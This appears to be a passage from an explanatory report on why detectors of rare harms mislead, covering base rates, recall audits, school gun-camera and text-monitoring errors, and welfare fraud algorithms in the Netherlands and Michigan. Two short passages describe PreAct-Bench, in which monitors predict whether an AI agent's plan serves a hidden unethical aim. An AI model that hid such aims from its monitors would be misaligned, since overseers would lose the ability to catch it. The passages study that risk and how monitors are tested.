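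Outside evidence can help distinguish A from B. Suppose a court has ordered A, but not B, to stay away from a former partner, and that 40% of dangerous people who send such messages are under an order like this, compared with 2% of harmless people who send them. The likelihood ratio is then 20 for A (40% divided by 2%) and about 0.6 for B (60% divided by 98%). If both have odds of 9 to 1,000 of being dangerous after the flag, this evidence raises A's chance of being dangerous to 15% and lowers B's to about 0.5%. Evidence of capacity, such as a gun licence, would be used in the same way.

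Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the later evidence adds something the earlier evidence did not contain. If two classifiers read the same message, an analyst who multiplied their ratios would count the same words twice and become far too confident.

### Precision on live traffic

Developers usually test a detector on a collection with a far higher proportion of dangerous cases than real life has. If the company tried its detector on 1,000 dangerous accounts and 1,000 harmless ones, it would flag 900 of the first and 1 of the second, for a precision of 99.9%. The same detector has a precision of 0.9% on live accounts. The harmless cases in real traffic are probably also more varied than those in a test set, and if so, the false-positive rate will differ too.

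*PreAct-Bench* (2026) illustrates how a balanced test set can make a bad detector look good. In this benchmark, a monitor reads the early steps of a plan carried out by an imaginary AI agent and predicts whether it will end in an unethical act, as half of the plans do. One very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had an F1 score of exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas. A monitor that flagged every plan would get the same score on this test, so the model probably did that. It still beat three purpose-built guard models, whose F1 scores averaged between 0.175 and 0.261.

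Hospitals have found similar gaps between test results and live performance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites outside tests of a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The alarm missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. A patient with an alert was therefore only 1.8 times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient (the 33% of cases caught, divided by 18%). Liu and colleagues warn that buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures, because vendors usually develop their models on a different population.

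In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing a model and its performance, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card separates offline evaluation on a fixed collection from online evaluation on live traffic, and includes a section on interpreting precision on live traffic. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call the publication a rare move in a field where organisations have had to rely on a handful of opaque classifiers.

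OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also gives the company's estimate that a flag would be about twice as likely to be right. The second estimate follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes the share of correct flags 1.9 times as high. But the ratio doesn't show how high that share is, since it could have risen from 4% to 8% or from 40% to 77%. The comparison also doesn't show what share of all abusive images the classifier finds, because both tools could be missing the same ones.

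A detector's precision depends on where it is used and what threshold is set. Among the companies that tried the classifier early, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI said that one flagged case in four led to a ban. Both figures could easily be correct, because the companies have different users, fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags, and a ban is a decision about an account rather than a finding about an image.

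Reviewers can check a flagged image by looking at it, but they have no such way to check a flag for violent intent. If a company reports that reviewers upheld 70% of its flags for threats, that figure measures how often reviewers agreed with the software based on the same messages, not how often the senders intended violence.

### Why operators seldom know their misses

In the million-account example, staff confirm about 8 of the 10 dangerous accounts. All 8 have flags, because staff read only flagged accounts. Calculating the detector's recall from those records would therefore give 100%, and would still give 100% if the detector had caught only 3 of the 10.

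Medical researchers have long known this problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when only patients who looked ill get the definitive examination. Computer scientists call the problem "selective labels." Bail is the usual example, since a court can learn whether a released defendant was arrested again but not whether a jailed one would have been. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds child protection, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only in cases that officials chose to investigate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

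*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that the error rate among checked cases can differ from the true error rate no matter how large the sample is. Statisticians can correct for the difference if they have a record of everything that influenced which cases people checked. They rarely have such a record, because reviewers and judges act partly on impressions they never write down.

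Acting on a flag also makes it harder to tell whether the flag was right. If police visit all 28 people whose flags survived review and none of them attacks anyone, the visits may have stopped eight attacks, or all 28 people may have been harmless. The Florida man's arrest left the same uncertainty. *Ground(less) Truth* criticises prediction methods that treat decisions and outcomes as independent when the decision was meant to change the outcome. Software trained on the records of those 28 visits might rate the most alarming accounts as the safest, because no attacks followed.

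An operator could find out what happens without intervention by not acting on a random sample of flags. This is reasonable when the possible harm is spam and the flag would have led to a warning message, but no company could defend it for credible threats to kill.

### Sampling the cases that passed

The direct way to estimate how many cases a system misses is to have people label a random sample of the cases it did not flag. For example, Wei and colleagues' keyword filter removed about 57,000 comments, of which 58%, or 33,000, were toxic. Of the 1.64 million comments it left up, 4.1%, or about 67,000, were toxic. The filter therefore caught about 33,000 of 100,000 toxic comments, a recall of 33%. Wei and colleagues had labels for the whole dataset, but a platform would have to estimate the 4.1% from a sample.

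How many cases people must read depends on how rare the misses are. To get within 20% of the true share, with 95% confidence, the number is approximately:

Sample size = 96 × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of unflagged cases that are misses. The 96 is 1.96²/0.2², where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Checking the keyword filter takes a sample of about 2,200 comments, which a small team could label in about a week. Wei and colleagues give sample sizes of 9,508 for a share of 1 in 100 and 95,941 for a share of 1 in 1,000. The invented company has missed one account among roughly 999,000, so it would need a sample of about 96 million accounts, but it has only a million.

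A smaller sample will most likely contain no misses, but that doesn't show that there are none. Suppose the company reads 10,000 random unflagged accounts and finds nothing dangerous. If the share of unflagged accounts that are misses is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. *Missing data as data* describes a general shortcut called the rule of three: if an event never occurs in n reports, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n.

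For the company, 3 in 10,000 would mean up to 300 missed accounts. Since the detector caught 9, its recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. To be confident that the detector catches at least half of the dangerous accounts, staff would have to read about 300,000 accounts and find no dangerous ones.

That calculation also assumes a reader would recognise a dangerous account. The payroll clerk who has decided to steal writes nothing unusual, so reviewers would mark her account as harmless, and the decision not to flag it would be counted as correct in the audit. Random sampling finds only the misses a careful reader can recognise, which may be a minority of the misses for violence or theft.

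Where the harm is visible and not too rare, auditors can reduce the amount of labelling. Wei and colleagues scored the unflagged comments with a second classifier and grouped them by score. People then labelled a random sample from each group, with more from the groups where the labels varied most, and the researchers weighted the results by group size. A poor second classifier makes this method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels. In their simulations, the method at best halved the labelling.

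Wei and colleagues also tried it on six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left up in December 2022. With only 400 labelled comments per forum, they estimated that moderators had removed at most 10% of the personal attacks in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and assumed that all of them were attacks. The r/legaladvice figure is probably much too high, since moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic.

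*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) makes more use of the classifier's scores. It uses a small labelled sample to estimate how likely an item with a given score is to break the rules, then applies these estimates to every item on the network. It also gives an upper bound that the true share of violations has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding, which is often more useful for screening than the estimate itself. However, the method needs examples of low-scoring violations to estimate how common they are, and a small sample may contain none.

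### Matched pairs

An auditor can test what a detector reacts to by writing two cases that differ in one respect and comparing their scores. Wang and colleagues' bomb and bread prompts were a test of this kind. For a threat detector, the two cases could differ only in the visible sign of danger. Two imaginary users have no weapons and no plans, but one writes "I'll kill my brother if he eats my leftovers again" and the other writes that he is annoyed with his brother. A large difference in score would mean the detector is reacting to a figure of speech.

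The other kind of pair would vary only the capacity to do harm. Two users make the same serious threat, but one account's records show a recent purchase of ammunition and the other's show a purchase of tennis balls. If the scores are identical, capacity did not affect them, either because the detector lacks the records or does not use them. Auditors generally have to invent such cases, because real users who differ in one respect usually differ in many others.

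*PreAct-Bench* has pairs of plans for the same task, one honest and one serving a hidden aim. Such pairs are hard to write well. In the first drafts, phrases such as "frame as" and "presented as" made the dishonest plans sound suspicious, so the researchers replaced them with neutral wording. Human readers then did very well, averaging an F1 score of 0.907. But the researchers had excluded annotators who scored below 0.3, so the average overstates what people can do. In addition, a language model wrote all the plans, and real schemers may leave different clues.

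Matched pairs can show what causes an error but not how often it occurs. An auditor who finds that a detector overreacts to jokes about murder still needs live data to learn how many of its flags are for jokes.

### Following up outcomes

When harm is too rare for random sampling, an auditor can start with everyone known to have committed a serious attack, find those who had accounts with the company, and check whether the detector had flagged them beforehand. If it had flagged 6 out of 20, the estimated recall would be 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. The interval is wide, but the auditor reads only 20 accounts instead of millions. The sample also includes people like the payroll clerk, whom someone reading their accounts would have passed over.

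The estimate will tend to be too low if the system works. People the police stop because of a flag never join the list of attackers, so the list contains too large a share of misses. Adding the stopped cases back requires judging which of them would have ended in violence. The list is also incomplete where crimes go unsolved or the attacker used an account that nobody can trace.

If an auditor follows flagged people over time and counts their arrests, a flag may help cause the arrest that appears to confirm it, because police watch flagged people more closely. The auditor can limit this problem by using outcomes recorded by people who did not know about the flag, such as hospital staff. A company that assigns cases to reviewers at random can also compare outcomes in cases handled by strict and lenient reviewers, since lenient reviewers leave alone some people whom strict ones would have acted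 on.

### Error rates by group

A single average can hide large differences between groups. OpenAI's model card gives the recall of its image classifier by age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images of Black children and 9.7–15.5% of the others, which made it two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image of a Black child. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that other classifiers have similar gaps, but the developers of those classifiers do not publish the figures.

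Auditors should compare recall and false-positive rates across groups, because precision (the share of flags that are right) can mislead on its own. If a detector has the same error rates for two groups but dangerous cases are ten times as common in one, its flags will be right much more often in that group. That difference would come from the base rates, not from the detector treating the groups differently.

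Small groups also need their own samples. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule of three separately to groups defined by age or sex. If a group makes up 5% of the company's 10,000 sampled accounts, the sample includes only 500 of its members. If no misses are found among them, the upper limit is 0.6%, twenty times the limit for the whole sample.

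## Why do weapon cameras and school monitoring raise alarms about harmless things?

Many American schools run software that scans camera footage for guns or pupils' writing for signs of violence. Neither kind of software can observe a plan, and serious attacks are so rare at any one school that most alarms are likely to be false, as with the company's million accounts.

### From a shape to an alert

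Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells a program called Gun Detect that analyses footage from a school's existing cameras. The Baltimore Banner reports that it searches individual frames for people and the objects around them. If the program finds something that resembles a firearm, it estimates the likelihood of a threat. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilert?* that estimates above a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who can pass them to the school. School officials then receive video, an enlarged image of the object and the alert's status, and decide whether to involve the police.

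A handgun far from the camera may be only a few pixels wide, which leaves the software little detail to work with. A lower threshold for raising an alert would catch more blurred or half-hidden guns, but it would also flag more phones, umbrellas and snack packets.

Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its schools by the following spring. The district says the system covers more than 7,000 cameras, though the state's Inspector General for Education put the number at 9,500.

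### The Baltimore County case

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He told Griffin (2025), a reporter for the *Banner*, that he finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a county police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, that should have ended the matter, because other staff received alerts only for information. But at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours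 were over, so that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The Inspector General reported the following month. According to the *Banner*'s account of the findings, the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag alone. His hand was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* quotes Omnilert's spokesman, who had similarly attributed the alert to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and "the way it was being held".

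Most of the other findings concerned people and procedures. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone viewing an alert this way on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. Investigators heard that administrators had received training before the system went live, but the district provided no attendance logs to confirm it. The investigators recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

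Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Their claims go further than the Inspector General's findings, and no court has tested them. They allege that six police cruisers surrounded them and that officers forced all four to the ground, then handcuffed and searched them. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) reports their further claim that the principal never checked whether the alert was still active. They also allege that she later texted colleagues "It was a bag of chips", with four laughing emojis. The county police, the school district and Omnilert declined to discuss the lawsuit. Omnilert did say it was "truly sorry" for the students' fear, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

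The detector made the original error, and Omnilert's monitoring staff did not catch it. The company says the system worked as designed because it sent a possible threat to people who could judge it. That is true of the first two minutes, when the district's reviewers caught the mistake. The armed response came from later failures: a cancellation that was easy to miss, a principal who could set off a police response on her own, and a police department that sent officers to an alert its own representative had helped to cancel.

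Some information also seems to have been lost as people passed the alert on. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* reports that the principal's message described the object as "maybe not" a gun. If so, her doubt did not reach the officers, who were responding to a person with a weapon. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students' lawyers propose that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. These measures would have stopped the police response at Kenwood even with the same faulty detector.

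All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias in the software, reasoning that it looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. But a program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if a dark object is harder to make out against dark skin. Only a comparison of error rates by group would show whether this software does. That comparison would not test for bias among the people who handled the alert, and Allen's grandfather questioned whether the principal would have called for police if the boys had been white.

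### How often a gun alert is right

The students allege that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false positives. Matthews points to more specific figures from the Inspector General. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. At those rates, 100,000 flagged objects would produce 4,000 alerts to schools and fewer than 40 calls to the police.

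The 1% figure is only a rough guide to precision, because some alerts that did not need the police were still reasonable responses to replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The share of alerts that showed a real firearm could be even lower than 1%, since some that needed the police did not involve a real gun.

Even so, the software may err very rarely on any one camera. The *Banner* reports only that staff received "thousands" of alerts. If the number was 3,000, each of the district's 7,000 cameras produced less than one alert in two years, on average.

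The students also allege that the software gave the object in Allen's hand a 90% probability of being a gun. Such a score does not necessarily mean that nine in ten similar alerts show guns, because guns are probably far rarer in live school footage than in the software's training images. Alerts with high scores may well be right more often than average, but the published figures do not break results down by score.

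The system prompted another search at Parkville High School on 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident. Police moved students to a safe place while crews checked the building, and they found no threat, according to *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun*.

### Guns the cameras miss

In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville shot dead a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert, and Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint* (2025) reports that it did not detect his gun. An injured student sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026. The student alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and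 how visible the weapon is. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

An American school district ran into several of those limits in August 2022, when it tested the software with armed police officers. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection* reports that one car park camera made no detections, even though an officer drew a weapon and held it up well within the advertised range. Another made two, both after the early morning light had improved, although an officer had walked around with a rifle for a long time. A lobby camera at the district office made seven, still fewer than the tester expected.

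The district did not count how often a weapon was in view, so its results cannot give a recall figure. One prompt detection is enough to raise the alarm, so a camera does not need to recognise a gun in every frame. Seven detections in a lobby may therefore be adequate, but none in a car park is a complete failure. The software has probably changed since 2022. The test is still more informative about misses than the alert records, because the district knew when guns were present.

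Even with better software, the cameras can detect only visible guns. An attacker can keep a gun in a bag until the moment of firing, so the warning may be only seconds long.

Even a correct detection shows only that somebody has the means to do harm. Every gun the software found in the 2022 test was held by a police officer. A pupil might carry a gun out of fear of somebody else, or have a replica for a play. Schools have good reason to respond to any real gun a pupil brings in, but the gun doesn't prove that the pupil planned an attack. A pupil who has planned an attack in detail and left the gun at home will look like everyone else on camera.

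### Software that reads pupils' work

Text monitoring looks for signs of intent instead of means. Gaggle, one of the main products, can scan a pupil's Google or Microsoft school account, including emails, documents, web links and calendar entries, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The Independent explains that algorithms look for possible signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide, among other problems, and alert school officials. Gaggle says "trained safety professionals" check flagged material first. Students suing the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that outside contractors do this work.

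A short story with a fight scene can contain the same words as a threat. One pupil in Vancouver, Washington, ended up in the principal's office over a story with mildly violent imagery. Her case appears in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a copy of an investigation by the Associated Press and the *Seattle Times*. A counsellor who knows the pupil can often resolve such a case in minutes, using information that is not in the document.

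Companies keep their false-alert rates private, so most of the public evidence comes from school districts' records. The Associated Press obtained the Lawrence district's records through a public records request (Fortune, 2025). Gaggle, the district's monitoring software, flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework triggered more than 200 false alarms, about one alert in six. The software also flagged suspected nudity in a photography class's work, and the school called in the students.

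That leaves a little over 400 alerts that officials considered real, a precision of roughly a third. This is far higher than the precision of Baltimore County's gun alerts, but the two aren't comparable because Gaggle screens for many kinds of trouble, most of them much more common than a gun in a school. An alert about a bullied pupil counts as correct even though the pupil is no danger to anyone. The Lawrence figures therefore don't show how often Gaggle is right about violence or how many pupils it missed.

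In Vancouver's school district, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of an alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. This may be because arts students write more fiction, though they could also differ in other ways. Either way, an alert does little to distinguish one student from another when so many have one.

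The harm a false alert does depends mostly on what adults do next. A counsellor in Vancouver said that alerts let her meet students she might not otherwise have met. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after her school's software flagged an offensive joke she made to classmates, according to Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*. Tennessee and Florida require schools to tell the police when pupils hint at violence in any form. In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged some 500 students over four years, and Futurism reports that at least 72 were arrested or hospitalised against their will. That share, about one in seven, measures how strongly the authorities reacted rather than how many students were dangerous.

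Monitoring can also compromise pupils' privacy. Reporters who asked Vancouver's schools for records inadvertently gained access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could read without a password.

### The case for the alarms, and how to test it

Schools accept false alarms because missing a real gun can lead to deaths. The Inspector General put the cost of Omnilert's monitoring service in Baltimore County at $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student. If the system stopped one shooting in a decade, most parents would think this cheap. The school district and the police told county councilman Julian Jones about cases in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". But the district's public statement does not describe any of these cases, so outsiders cannot judge whether the camera made the difference.

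The district could test this claim with its own records. For each alert that led to a call to the police, it could publish whether there was a real gun, who had it, and whether somebody had already noticed. It could also list every gun staff found in a school by any means and check how many the cameras had flagged first, and how much earlier. This would reveal guns the cameras missed, though it would not measure lives saved. Testers could measure recall properly by running unannounced drills with replica weapons, at different distances and in different light, and counting every appearance.

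Maryland has begun a two-year study of ways to detect weapons in its middle and high schools. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) covers the first year, when the study documented the systems schools already use.

To test text monitoring, counsellors could assess a mixed group of flagged and randomly chosen pupils without knowing which were which. If they had serious concerns about far more of the flagged pupils, and had not already known about most of them, the alerts would be providing useful new information. A district that introduced the software at some schools a year before others could also compare hospital admissions for self-harm between the two groups during that year. Shootings are too rare for such a comparison, so it would remain much harder to check whether monitoring prevents them than whether it helps pupils in distress.

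## What do fraud detectors flag instead of fraud?

Welfare offices and banks screen for dishonesty much as schools screen for violence, but they have a statistical advantage because wrong claims are common. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that Rotterdam found some breach of the rules in about 21% of a random sample of its welfare recipients. Software that flags wrong claims can therefore be right fairly often. But most agencies want to find fraud, and a wrong claim is only a proxy for it.

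Fraud software mostly finds mismatches between records. A mismatch is good evidence of error, weaker evidence of intent, and very weak evidence of the ability to take a large sum. Fraud requires intent to deceive, so a claimant who misreads a form has made an error, while one who knowingly gives a false answer has committed fraud. Knowing which one happened doesn't let an agency work out how much the person could take. A mother who lies about her working hours can take at most one family's benefit, while someone who controls sixty families' claims could take sixty times as much.

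### Learning from old investigations

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Its developers trained it on people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". For each person they had 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, languages, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The model combined 500 decision trees to give each person a score between 0 and 1. Each tree sorted people using up to nine questions, and each new tree was built to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000. Some only had to show bank statements, but others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

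Dutch law requires welfare recipients to report changes in their finances or living situation, and Rotterdam told the reporters that it wanted to find unreported changes quickly. Someone who forgot to mention a new flatmate could therefore get the same "fraud" label as someone who hid a salary.

The labels also depended on how the city had chosen people to investigate. Some came from random checks, others from anonymous tips or from campaigns against one group, such as all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues explain that if tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and tips mostly concern women, the model will learn that being a woman predicts fraud, even if women cheat no more than men. Age was the most important variable in the model, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

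To find out what affected the model's scores, Braun and colleagues copied the training records, changed one characteristic in every copy and compared the results. People were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk when their records showed poor Dutch instead of good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high-risk. The reporters did not have outcomes for each group, so they could not test whether the higher scores were accurate. People who struggle with Dutch may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms, in which case the score would predict errors fairly well but not dishonesty.

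Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, the model would find one in about 32%, or 315 breaches in 1,000 investigations instead of 210. The city would have had about 6,300 breaches in all, so the investigations would still have missed 95% of them. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021.

Investigators can also bias the training labels. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis of 1,682 files from the fraud unit of the Dutch benefits agency UWV. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of those in the files but received 74% of the fines, or 3.6 times as many per person as people with Dutch surnames. The two groups' cases may have differed, and nobody did the further research the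 analysts recommended. A 2015 work instruction listed "country of origin" as a possible risk characteristic, though the agency says it never used that characteristic. Whatever the reason for the gap, a model trained on those fines would predict fraud more often for people with non-Dutch surnames. If its developers removed surnames, it could make much the same predictions from language or neighbourhood.

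### How a missing signature became fraud

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and calculates the correct amount afterwards, so an honest family can easily end up owing money. In 2013 the office introduced a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the model's design from government documents and an investigation by the data protection regulator.

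Developers built the model by comparing past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, and the total was its risk score. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to applicants with the highest scores and passed their files to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster but could not see what had raised the score.

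One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because citizenship changed the score.

The score was meant to predict inaccuracy, but officials and office rules then treated inaccuracy as dishonesty. If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid their own share of the fees late, the office could reclaim everything it had paid. If the office had labelled the parent a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000, it also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking. Parents recorded this way could not repay in instalments.

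The €3,000 rule hit poor families hardest, because the benefit covered up to 96% of their childcare costs but only a third of a rich family's. Suppose two families each spend €8,000 on childcare, forget the same signature, are labelled as frauds and have to repay the whole benefit. The poorer family owes €7,680, so the office presumes it acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The office doesn't presume this of the richer family, which owes about €2,660.

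*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concluded that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It also criticised the financial incentives for the tax office, which had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its detection methods. Money reclaimed over a missing signature counted as much as money reclaimed from a thief, so a detector that confused mistakes with fraud would have looked successful by that measure.

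The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by that summer 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The model was only one cause. The tax office also kept a blacklist of about 250,000 people, and the regulator found that an anonymous report from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

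### Michigan's computer-made fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to search claimants' records for discrepancies and automatically accuse claimants of fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS flagged a discrepancy, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided the case using a logic tree (a fixed series of if-then rules) and began collecting the money, if necessary from wages and tax refunds. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that claimants who did not return the questionnaire were found to have committed fraud. Some who returned it were also found to have committed fraud because they chose certain multiple-choice answers.

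Some of the discrepancies came from the software's arithmetic. The court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* describes an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a person's earnings over all the weeks in a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. She has earned $6,500, or $500 a week averaged over 13 weeks. The software would therefore credit her with $500 in each of the eight weeks for which she had truthfully reported no wages.

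The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the state's later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

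The best estimate of the error rate for findings that the computer made alone is the 85% from the completed review. The best-known figure is 93%, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), but it covered only some of the cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state auditor had earlier found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who do not, so that figure is a poor guide to the rest.

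The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped but doesn't prove it, because the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger to begin with. A 44% error rate would also be very high for a process that ends in a fraud penalty.

According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than its error rate suggests. If the state had used it only to send letters asking people to check their claims, many of its flags would have been useful. Instead, some of the people accused of fraud lost their homes or went bankrupt, as Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about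 3,000 of the accused.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look, so the city could investigate fewer people and find more real problems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines the code and the results, which the city released on request.

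The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was nationality, gender or ethnicity. Its designers chose a type of algorithm whose workings people can inspect. It predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", not whether it was fraudulent. That label came from past investigations, and the city admitted it was open to subjective interpretation.

City staff then tried the first version on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. These are the results for people with and without Dutch nationality:

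| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared much worse on the third measure, since those with nothing to investigate were far more likely to be flagged. Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a larger share of their flags were wrong. Both results are possible because staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When that share differs between groups, no imperfect model can equalise every measure. The difference may not be real, because it rests on the same subjective judgement as the labels.

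The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It weighted the training examples according to the applicant's nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city said in the Dutch government's algorithm register that it expected the model to treat groups more equally than its staff did and to judge applications better.

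In the summer of 2023, the city used the model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse also found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance of an investigation finding something hardly changed. The base rate probably explains part of this. More than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", whereas the city's staff had normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the threshold for a flag was probably too low. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

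Amsterdam gives a more favorable account on its openresearch.amsterdam project page, where it states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The pilot could not settle the disagreement because the model had completely replaced the old method, leaving nothing to compare it with. The city would have had an answer if it had sent half the applications to its staff and half to the model. It dropped the project in November 2023. In 2025, Lighthouse reported with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, in an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that the city itself had found the system neither fair nor effective enough.

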